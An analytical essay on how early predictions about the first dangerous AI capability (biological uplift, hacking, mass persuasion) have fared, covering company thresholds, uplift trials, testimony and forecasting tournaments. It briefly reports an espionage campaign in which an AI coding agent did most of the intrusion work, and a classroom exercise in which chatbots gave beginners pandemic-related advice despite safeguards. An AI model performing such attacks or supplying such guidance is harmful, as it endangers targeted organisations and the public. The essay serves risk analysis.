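# Early predictions of which dangerous AI capability would arrive first, and how they fared

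## What it means for a dangerous capability to arrive first

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine, including cyber-offense, persuasion and weapons acquisition. They distinguished capability from propensity, a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully. A model may be able to write a working attack but refuse to, and a developer can create such a model without intending to.

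Between 2021 and 2023, some forecasters, company leaders and officials said which of these hazards they expected first. Many named mass persuasion or help with biological weapons, and some named hacking. Enough has happened since to check these predictions, but the results depend on what counts as arriving. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about which predictions were right.

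At the end of 2025, a biologist and a network engineer might have disagreed about which hazard came first. The biologist could have argued for biology by citing OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model.) In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level at which its rules require extra safeguards before release. Transformer noted in *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* that this was the first time OpenAI had done so in this domain. The same card rated the product's hacking skills below High.

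The engineer says hacking arrived first, and cites Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

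Both have their facts right. The biologist is counting a company's decision about what a model might enable, and OpenAI wrote in that card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The engineer is counting something that people actually did. A third person who counts only mass casualties or economic catastrophe could read the same two documents and conclude that neither hazard had arrived.

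### Chatbots and agents

In 2023, people were basing their forecasts on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. GPT-4 could answer a typed question, but the person who asked had to carry out any action that followed. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system*, a prediction-market question that seems to date from that year, includes its author's judgement that no released system, including GPT-4, had even "low-level autonomous capabilities". That was a modest bar, requiring roughly that reasonable people would feel tempted to give the system real tasks with something at stake.

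An agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools to reach a goal. It is usually built around a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. ChatGPT agent's tools were a web browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside sources such as a user's Google Drive.

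In the espionage campaign, the human operators chose the targets and built the surrounding software. Claude Code then surveyed the victims' systems, wrote code to exploit their weaknesses and gathered passwords. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. A chatbot could have advised the same hackers, but they would have had to do most of that work themselves.

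### Five senses of arrival

The quickest evidence to obtain is a model's score on a test that stands in for the hazard. For hacking, the test might be a puzzle in which the solver breaks into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden string. For biology, it might be a set of questions about why a laboratory experiment failed. Test results can conflict sharply, even on similar skills. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, every model that OpenAI compared, including GPT-4o from 2024, beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, every model fell short of 42%, the median score of a group of PhD scientists. Judged by the virology questions, models were skilled at laboratory troubleshooting by 2024, but judged by the protocol questions, they still lacked that skill in July 2025. OpenAI also warned that a test might understate a model's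 ability, because better prompting could bring out more, or overstate it, because a model with web access could look up the answers.

Arrival can also mean that a model crosses a company threshold, a capability level that the developer sets in advance and ties to stronger safeguards. TechInformed, summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026, describes these as "if-then" commitments. Anthropic says the purpose is to know when to upgrade its protections. Because a threshold ought to trigger safeguards early, before anyone is hurt, a crossing is weak evidence that harm is close.

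Companies often treat a model as past a capability threshold because they cannot rule this out, a practice called precautionary designation. Anthropic did so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It released the model under "ASL-3", a tier of safeguards aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better in tests than the previous model, and Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific backgrounds who tried to develop such weapons.

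This hedge made at least two forecasting questions written in advance hard to resolve. One, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, required a designation "without hedging", and its author leaned towards leaving it unresolved after reading Anthropic's wording. Another, *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, asked whether the first model to qualify would do so because of misuse or autonomy, a small version of the question of which hazard comes first. It required a clear public disclosure that a model had qualified, and "we cannot rule it out" fits that requirement poorly.

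A precautionary designation still has practical effects. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that OpenAI's case for the product's safety now depended on safeguards, whereas earlier the company could argue that the model was too weak to do much damage.

Other designations have firmer evidence behind them. OpenAI first thought that its model Astra might reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. After more evaluations, it said in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that it believed the model met that threshold. Even a well-supported designation doesn't show that a model has caused harm. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that by late October a cheaper model at the same level was on general sale with Astra's protections, and that OpenAI's example of high-volume work for it was entering invoices into accounting software.

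A company can even declare a threshold met without a model that meets it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes an Anthropic filing of November 10, 2026 about the company's threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had seen Anthropic's unredacted figures, thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that. The crossing has an official date, but the experts closest to the data disagree by about four months on when it happened.

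Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful or dual-use task with AI than with the resources they already had. Neither a score nor a designation measures this. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group the model and another group only older tools, set both the same task, and have experts grade the work. The difference between the groups' grades is the uplift. It can be small even when the model is very capable, because a search engine may turn up the same material or people may fail to act on good advice.

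The size of the measured gain depends heavily on which "older tools" serve as the baseline. For help to novices with biological or chemical threats, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. Anthropic compared novices using Opus 4 with novices using Google or earlier models, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the level of performance was "significantly greater" with Opus 4. If each model is compared only with last year's, each gain may look trivial while the total since 2021 keeps growing. OpenAI gave almost exactly this reason for its precaution with ChatGPT agent.

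Expert opinion about uplift is weaker evidence than a trial, but it is often the only evidence available. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They expected it to help graduate students and others with laboratory experience considerably. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skill, a form of tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to pass on in writing. The model also got some details wrong, and these errors could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

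The network engineer was counting real misuse and incidents, in which somebody uses a model to attack or defraud someone, or a system does damage that nobody asked for. Such events carry more weight than any test, but they are dated by when they were discovered. Anthropic acknowledged that it can see only how people use its own models, so an earlier campaign on another company's model could have gone unnoticed.

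In the last sense, a capability arrives when it causes serious harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Shevlane and colleagues describe tens of thousands of lives lost, or financial damage on a scale similar to OpenAI's. The espionage campaign, as Anthropic described it, falls far below both thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, predicts that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse does. That prediction applies to models that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can withdraw them.

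A hypothetical example shows how far apart in time the five can be. Suppose people worry that AI will help criminals make counterfeit medicines. In 2030 a model outscores pharmacists on a written exam about tablet manufacture. In 2031 its developer cannot rule out that the model would help an amateur, so it declares a threshold passed. In 2033 police raid a workshop and find that the owner planned the whole business with a chatbot. In 2035 a university completes a trial in which volunteers with the model produce convincing dummy pills twice as often as volunteers with a search engine. In 2041 a batch of fake heart medicine kills several thousand people.

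All five dates are defensible, and they span eleven years. Their order can also vary, since in this example criminals misused the capability before researchers had finished measuring it. The deaths might never happen if pharmacies learn to check every box. If a second hazard, such as AI-run insurance fraud, had its first test result in 2031 and its first real case in 2032, counterfeit medicines would have arrived first by test result but second by misuse. A forecaster who had bet on counterfeit medicines in 2029 could then be judged right or wrong.

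### Growth and severity

The speed at which a capability improves is a separate matter from when it arrives. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. That is a striking rate, but it gives no date. If a capability stands at level L, starts to matter at level T, and doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂(T ÷ L)

and the rate supplies only d. Take a skill that doubles every six months but has to become 64 times greater before it matters. It needs six doublings, or three years. Another skill doubles only every two years but needs just one doubling, so it arrives a year sooner.

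Nobody knows T for a real hazard, and it changes as defenders improve. The faster a skill grows, the less an error in T shifts the predicted date. If T is really four times what a forecaster assumed, the date slips by two doubling times, which is one year for the fast skill and four for the slow one. This assumes steady growth along a single scale, which is a reasonable simplification for some skills but doubtful for something like laboratory technique.

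OpenAI lists severity, or how bad the worst case would be, as one of five criteria for tracking a hazard closely, separate from whether the hazard is plausible or measurable. The worst case in biology, a novel pathogen that kills millions of people, is among the most severe, but that does not mean it is near. Shevlane and colleagues observe in a footnote that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI's biological capabilities raise real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing a weapon.

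Severity can still affect which capability is recorded as arriving first, because a developer that fears one hazard more than another has reason to test for it earlier and to treat a threshold as crossed on thinner evidence. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because the potential harm is greater. The thresholds may also differ in how hard they are to reach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the High level for biology leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, while the High level for hacking requires "automating" the work, so AI could make human hackers far more effective without reaching it. If that is right, biology reached High earlier partly because of how OpenAI defined the levels. OpenAI's ratings also support the opposite answer, because the first model it designated as Critical reached that level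 in cybersecurity.

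## The 2022–2023 prediction that help with biological weapons would come first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the clearest dated prediction about biological weapons in testimony to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on July 25, 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorted AI's risks into three groups by when he expected them. The short-term group covered existing or imminent problems, including bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. In the medium term, which he put at two to three years, AI might become so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse it for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". The long-term group covered increasingly autonomous systems that people may struggle to control and that, at the extreme, might threaten humanity as a whole.

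The medium-term window, counted from the hearing, runs from July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei was a little less precise when he answered questions, telling the senators to plan for 2025 or 2026, with "some chance of 2024" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He thought truly autonomous models would arrive later than the biological risks, though perhaps not much later.

"Biology first" is a simplification. Amodei put misinformation earlier and said at the hearing that it had already arrived. Among the hazards that could cause mass destruction, he stressed biology most, but he also named cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry, and gave none of them a later date. He did not claim that AI would help with biological weapons before it helped with hacking. His emphasis on biology may have reflected how bad an attack could be as much as how soon it might come. He cited both imminence and severity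 when he asked for biology, cyber and radiological materials to have top priority in safety testing.

The forecast was also conditional, as Amodei saw a substantial risk "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Anthropic had already trained its public model to be less likely to answer harmful biological requests, and it had built systems to catch users who broke its rules. The forecast is therefore hard to score, because if nobody mounts an AI-assisted attack by July 2026, the guardrails may be the reason. But Amodei was predicting a capability, which could exist without an attack. Of the five senses of arrival, measured uplift comes closest to what he described, and the fairest test would give novices a model with its safeguards switched off.

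### The argument and the objections to it

Amodei's reasoning had four parts:

1. Some steps in causing biological harm require specialised expertise that people cannot get from Google or textbooks.
2. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably.
3. If progress continued at the same pace, systems would be able to fill in all of them in two to three years.
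4. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

Amodei based his claim about the models of 2023 on a six-month study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts. He described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. His testimony doesn't give the number of experts, the tasks, the grading or any comparison with people who lacked AI. Secrecy was reasonable because a detailed account might help an attacker, but it left the public to take the central evidence on trust. Amodei added that the government officials and private researchers whom Anthropic had briefed all found the results disquieting, but their reaction gave outsiders nothing more to check.

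The oldest objection concerns tacit knowledge, such as a knack for noticing that a procedure is going wrong before any instrument shows it. It's unclear how a model would learn this from text. Other expertise is missing from textbooks because it's in obscure papers that only specialists read, and a model trained on enough text might well supply it. Amodei's description covers both kinds of expertise, but his argument is much stronger for the written kind. A defender could reply that a chatbot can still coach a person who describes what went wrong. In July 2023, nobody had published a trial showing how far such coaching could replace years of training.

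Both sides could cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to develop biological weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper on how different kinds of AI could contribute to misuse, repeats the hypothesis that the cult failed because its lead scientist, who had a PhD in virology, apparently misunderstood a basic point about the material he was working with. A chatbot might have corrected him. But if a trained scientist with an organisation behind him could fail, a novice with a chatbot would have a great deal to get right, and correcting one misunderstanding would not have guaranteed that the rest of the cult's project worked.

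A second doubt was whether the models of 2023 offered anything that a search engine did not. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* treats this as an open question. It gives reasons to expect an advantage, then or later: a language model can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level, and point out things that the user did not know to ask about. But nobody had yet measured whether there was one. Amodei's claim that models filled in some steps "unreliably" is compatible with no uplift at all, because a novice who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones may waste more time than he saves.

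The extrapolation is where the dates come from. Amodei estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying three quantities: the number of chips used to train it, the speed of each chip, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He said that the number of chips was growing by two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. The slowest combination of these figures gives

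2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year

and the fastest gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year. Over two to three years, that is anywhere from about 32 times to 8,000 times.

These numbers are enormous, but they measure what goes into a model, and a growth rate alone doesn't show when a model will gain a particular ability. Amodei also needed to explain how more training effort would lead to models that could supply the missing steps, and the public testimony doesn't do this. He had helped document the smooth improvement of AI systems at OpenAI from 2018 onwards, which is a reason to expect better models but weaker support for the claim that they would supply every missing step within three years.

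A project that depends on many steps fails if any one of them does. As a toy example, suppose a novice needs a model's help with each of ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. He completes the project about once in a thousand attempts. If the model is right 90% of the time, he succeeds in about one attempt in three, and at 99% he succeeds in about nine in ten. A model can therefore look almost useless for years and then quickly become dangerous, which supports Amodei's plea to act early. But a sceptic could reply that a single difficult step, perhaps one that requires manual skill, could block the project however good the model becomes at the other nine. The example also leaves out that people can repeat a failed step or find help elsewhere.

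Even with complete instructions, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher who testified beside Amodei, imagined a worst case in which an autonomous system orders DNA online and hires people who may not realise what they are helping to make. Suppliers can refuse such orders or alert somebody. How much protection that offers depends on whether they check, and in 2023 many people who worried about biological risk considered the checks too weak.

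Forecasters in a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks often doubted that states or terrorists would want biological weapons. They reasoned that such weapons are expensive and difficult to develop, that nobody can aim them well, and that other ways of killing people are available. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported that some participants disagreed. These participants suggested that a state without nuclear weapons might want a deterrent, that a group bent on killing everyone wouldn't care about aim, and that technology might bring down the cost. Doubts about motive don't contradict Amodei's conclusion, because he said only that more people would be *able* to attack. Motive does affect how many attacks to expect, but a few capable people with the wrong motives might be enough to cause a disaster.

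### The evidence available by the end of 2023

One of the results that Bengio cited predated ChatGPT and did not involve chatbots. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) described how researchers deliberately misused software for finding new medicines. The software normally avoids toxic molecules, but the researchers made it favour them. In six hours it produced tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons, according to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the work a thought experiment that had turned into a computational proof.

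The result was fairly narrow. The software only predicted that the molecules were toxic, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. The operators were specialists, two of them employed by a drug-discovery company, so the exercise is weak evidence about what novices could do. It also concerned chemical agents, as Lawfare noted, and these cannot spread from person to person as infections can. Within weeks, von Csefalvay (2022) published a rebuttal, *A different shade of grey*, calling the fear "unreasonable" and remarking that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. That seems a fair point about attackers, since a long list of new candidates doesn't help someone who struggles to make and use a known agent. The exercise holds up better as a warning to an industry that had not thought much about misuse.

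A classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to Amodei's concern, because the people using the chatbots had no scientific training. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Soice and colleagues, describes three groups of three or four students and instructors. Each group had one hour and one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots. The groups tried to find out how far the chatbots would guide them towards causing a pandemic, from the first idea to obtaining what they would need, and the researchers published the results because they found the answers worrying.

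Soice and colleagues described their work as a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous set of experiments, with no repeated prompts or detailed records. The students had no relevant technical background, but they had already heard experts talk about biological risk, so they knew more about the subject than a random member of the public. They could also use search engines on their own devices, and no group worked without chatbots. The exercise therefore cannot show how much the chatbots added. It also did not test tacit knowledge, because nobody had to make anything. Soice and colleagues justified publication partly on the grounds that the pathogens the chatbots discussed were unlikely to cause a pandemic if released.

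The exercise supports the modest claim that the safeguards on 2023 chatbots did not reliably stop beginners from getting dangerous-sounding advice. This gave developers a reason to improve those safeguards. But the exercise is weak evidence that the beginners got any closer to a weapon during the hour.

Amodei also pointed senators to Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, who had raised similar concerns in March. Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, named three "grave security challenges" without ranking them: novel cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons. The first of his eight recommendations was that the Department of Homeland Security should keep its cybersecurity work abreast of AI. The last was to invest more in biosecurity and biodefence,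 because AI might help design pathogens more destructive than natural ones. In his April testimony to another Senate committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) said much the same and listed new cyber weapons and bioweapons together as what kept him up at night. His judgement deserves some weight because he had held senior posts in US intelligence and the White House. But he presented no data on what AI could do in biology, and nothing in his testimony implies that biology would come before hacking.

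The largest body of forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, generalists selected for their accurate records, and 80 experts, of whom 14 specialised in biological risk. They made forecasts, debated them in teams, and revised their answers. The organisers kept the questions about catastrophic pathogens out of these discussions because a written debate might have spread dangerous ideas. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys before and after.

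*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median forecasts for events before 2100. Superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 0.8%, and biorisk experts put it at 3%. For human extinction from an engineered pathogen, the medians were 0.01% and 1%. Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the final survey, so the expert figures rest on few people. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and they suspected that their biorisk experts worried more about catastrophe than most specialists did.

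Every group in the tournament considered biology less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons. This seems to conflict with the biology-first view, but I don't think it is strong evidence against Amodei's prediction.

The forecasters estimated deaths over most of a century and finished before ChatGPT came out. Nobody asked them which dangerous ability AI would acquire first. A person can consistently believe both that a biological catastrophe is unlikely this century and that help with biological weapons will be the first serious hazard from AI.

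Most forecasting teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, but they disagreed about how hard it would remain to create one that was both deadly and contagious. For most questions about the use of biological weapons, they started from a historical rate of zero, because they counted only attacks that had caused the specified number of deaths. Starting from zero is sensible when conditions stay the same, but Amodei argued that conditions were about to change. The superforecasters' past accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

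### From testimony to policy

Senators of both parties took up the biological warning, as TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported the next day. The warning also lost some of its qualifications. Amodei left the condition about guardrails out of his spoken opening statement, although he returned to the need for restraints near the end. He had described a conditional risk in two to three years, but Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the written testimony, said that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less.

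Three months later, on October 30, 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that set a stricter reporting rule for biological models. It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also listed powerful cyberattacks among the dangers of advanced models, but it set no lower threshold for models that specialise in code.

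The lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, which are design tools that usually take expertise to use well. The concern with them is closer to the one raised by the drug-discovery software of 2022, or to Matheny's fear of pathogens worse than natural ones. Amodei had described a somewhat different danger, from general-purpose systems that explain difficult steps to people who lack expertise. Chatbots, including those the MIT students had questioned, came under the higher general threshold.

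## The 2021–2023 prediction that mass persuasion would come first

Amodei told senators in July 2023 that misinformation had already arrived. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, had made AI propaganda the first serious harm in *What 2026 looks like*, a detailed story about the near future that he published on August 6, 2021. He wrote down what he thought would happen in 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He admitted that he had made up many of the details, and he expected the real world to depart from the story quickly.

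In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI persuasion first appears in a fairly benign form, helping to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022. By 2024 several groups are training large models to change people's minds. Russia and others use them to produce much more online propaganda at low cost. Publishers have AI write many versions of a headline or opening paragraph and test which one keeps people reading. Political campaigns go further and use polls to reward a model when its output moves readers towards a chosen opinion. Social networks nudge users away from saying things that censors would remove, and chatbots steer people towards approved views. China uses the same methods more eagerly.

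The entry for 2025 is mostly about other topics, but in it AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. By 2026 the propaganda has improved surprisingly fast, and the laws against it are patchy. Models that censor and persuade are expensive to build, so small companies use large companies' models and accept the slant built into them. The internet has split into four territories, which belong to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Most people stay inside one territory and adopt its opinions without noticing. Many Western governments are gridlocked because the same environment shaped their politicians.

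The main text describes no cyberattacks or biological weapons. Kokotajlo may have left hacking out because he didn't think it central to the story, so the omission isn't a forecast that it would come late. He did put propaganda before useful agents. In his scenario for 2024, AI systems that attempt long tasks get distracted and end up producing gibberish, and assistants that can do serious work arrive only in 2026. He later explained that an AI takeover happens in his unfinished draft for 2027. Someone who had used the scenario to decide what to prepare for would have started with propaganda and had about two more years to get ready for agents.

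In a comment from around the time of ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo wrote that he was "a bit less concerned" about AI persuasion. He was not sure why, and suggested that he might just be in a better mood. He graded the whole scenario in 2026 for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

### Altman's post and the researchers' worries

On October 25, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, showing 3.7 million views. Lee (2023) reported it as a warning in the Fox News article *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

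Altman compared persuasion only with general intelligence, so he did not predict that persuasion would be the first dangerous capability. He mentioned neither hacking nor biology. If AI became superhuman at hacking in 2026, at persuasion in 2030 and at everything else in 2040, his prediction would have been right even though persuasion came second.

The comparison is also an easy one for persuasion to win. Suppose AI counts as superhuman at general intelligence only when it beats people at every important mental skill. If T is the date when it passes people at each skill, then

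T(general) = max[T(persuasion), T(hacking), T(biology), …]

On this definition no skill can arrive later than general intelligence, so the forecast's only real claim is that superhuman persuasion would arrive "well before" it. Altman gave no dates and did not define superhuman persuasion. A model that is more persuasive than the average campaign volunteer in a ten-minute chat might qualify, and so might one that could turn a whole country against its government, but the two could arrive decades apart.

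Two years later, Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about intentional takeover, according to the episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Accidental persuasion can happen without a propagandist, so it differs from most of what Kokotajlo described.

Many AI researchers shared the general worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79%. AI that lets dangerous groups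 make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations each got 73%.

The 13-point gap between false information and engineered viruses is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is about two points either way for each figure. But it is weak evidence of which one researchers expected first. A researcher who expected a flood of deepfakes in 2024 and an engineered virus in 2050 could have given the same answers as one who expected the reverse. As Grace and colleagues pointed out, respondents might also call a scenario concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, and those who did were experts in AI, not in how voters or terrorists behave.

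In January 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a more careful account of how persuasion might work. It focused on covert or deceptive attempts to sway an audience. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, Stanford and a Georgetown University research centre, drew on a 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They concluded with high confidence that language models would be useful to propagandists, but they said their projections were not meant as explicit forecasts, and they did not rank persuasion against other hazards.

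Their work was also not wholly independent of the 2021 scenario. Kokotajlo had cited an earlier report from the Georgetown centre, and Goldstein and colleagues thanked him for comments on a draft. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

### From cheap text to changed opinions

Together, these sources suggest an argument for expecting persuasion early. Language models are best at producing fluent text, and a lot of propaganda is text. Automation brings the cost of each message close to zero, and a model can rewrite the message to suit each reader. A propagandist who can send enough tailored messages should therefore be able to shift opinion on a large scale. This would require neither a laboratory nor a model that can carry out a long series of actions without a mistake.

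The main dissent appeared in October 2023, the month of Altman's post. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because demand for misinformation and the difficulty of reaching people with it limited its spread much more than supply did. Shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the Oxford Internet Institute publicised their commentary in *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, in which Simon urged that moral panics should not drive the debate about regulation.

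The claim about fluent text was already well supported. Goldstein and colleagues described experiments in which people did only slightly better than chance at telling multi-paragraph news articles by GPT-3, a 2020 model, from real ones. In another study, researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered the two kinds at indistinguishable rates on some topics and answered GPT-3's slightly less often on others.

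These results show that a model could pass for a person, which is easier than changing anyone's mind. A legislator may answer a letter and still vote as before. The study that came closest to testing persuasion found that GPT-3's propaganda articles were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. That was impressive for a model of its time, but it was no more than propagandists could already do. The finding also doesn't establish how much the real campaigns had achieved.

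Simon, Altay and Mercier doubted that better quality would matter much. Anyone with Photoshop had long been able to make a convincing fake, and they noted that journalists and fact-checkers were struggling more with cropped pictures and real pictures in a false context than with deepfakes. This is a good reason to doubt that more polished fakes would transform politics, but it doesn't address how models could help someone stay hidden. Russian military intelligence ran a website called Inside Syria Media Center with invented journalists, and the operation was exposed after an editor elsewhere noticed that they had plagiarised one another. A language model could have written original articles for each of them.

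The saving on each message can be worked out. Goldstein and colleagues compared a person who writes posts with a person who checks a model's posts and throws away the bad ones. Let w be the hourly wage, H the number of posts someone can write in an hour, R the number someone can review in an hour, p the share of the model's posts that are usable, and c the cost of generating one. A usable post then costs

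w ÷ H for the human writer, and (c + w ÷ R) ÷ p for the model and its reviewer.

When c is small enough to ignore, using the model is cheaper if R ÷ H is greater than 1 ÷ p. For example, if only one post in five is usable, the reviewer has to read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which isn't demanding.

But the model's cheaper posts still cost money if someone has to check them. Suppose a writer and a reviewer each earn $20 an hour, the writer produces ten posts an hour, and the reviewer can check a hundred. The writer's posts cost $2 each. If one in five of the model's posts is usable, each usable post costs $1, and even if all of them were usable, each would cost 20 cents. The cost approaches zero only if the propagandist trusts the model enough to stop checking. That may be fine for someone who just wants to cause confusion, but it is risky for an operation that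 depends on a believable false identity.

Besides a capable model and access to it, a campaign needs a way to distribute its messages and an audience that comes to believe them. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that the cost of reaching people was the bottleneck. Suppose a campaign spends a fifth of its budget on writing and the rest on accounts, advertising and other ways of getting attention. If the writing became free, the same budget would pay for only a quarter more activity.

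Models can also reduce some of those other costs, such as the cost of maintaining fake identities, but platforms respond. After automated accounts flooded Twitter with repeated text, the company changed how it selected trending topics, and some well-funded state propagandists switched to identities that people ran by hand. Language models might automate those identities too, but platforms could respond again.

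Kokotajlo's scenario mostly avoids this bottleneck because many of its persuaders already run the news feeds and chatbots, so they don't have to buy people's attention. The dissent therefore applies less to his scenario, but the scenario also depends on what powerful companies and governments would choose to do, as well as on what AI would be able to do. Kokotajlo did concede that he had probably exaggerated how many people rely on sites such as Twitter and Reddit, after Grace, who later led the survey, pointed out that many older Americans get their news from television, radio or print.

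The objection about demand is that more false stories would change little, because the people who consume most of them already have more than they could ever read. According to the research that Simon, Altay and Mercier reviewed, the average internet user sees very little misinformation, and a small group of active, vocal users consumes most of it. These users tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions.

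This seems right for false news stories that people seek out, but influence operations can work in other ways. When Idaho asked for public comments on changes to its Medicaid programme in 2019, a student submitted comments written by GPT-2, a weaker model than GPT-3, and volunteers later could not tell them from human ones. Such a trick targets officials who want to know what the public thinks, so it doesn't depend on how many people enjoy reading misinformation. Propaganda can also be true but one-sided, and figures on how rare false stories are don't count it.

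Simon, Altay and Mercier added that AI could also improve reliable news. Because reliable content is much more common, they estimated that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for AI to add more reading of misinformation than of reliable news. If people see 50 accurate items for every false one, a 1% gain for the accurate items adds as much reading as a 50% gain for the false ones. But this comparison assumes that one extra accurate article makes up for one extra false one, and an accurate football report doesn't correct a false rumour about where to vote.

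Tailoring was the least settled part of the argument. Goldstein and colleagues thought a model could write a different article for every combination of reader characteristics, which would be impractical for human writers, but they were unsure how much more persuasive tailoring would make the articles. The dissenters cited evidence that personalised political messages usually have small effects, and noted that the language models of 2023 had no direct information about individual users.

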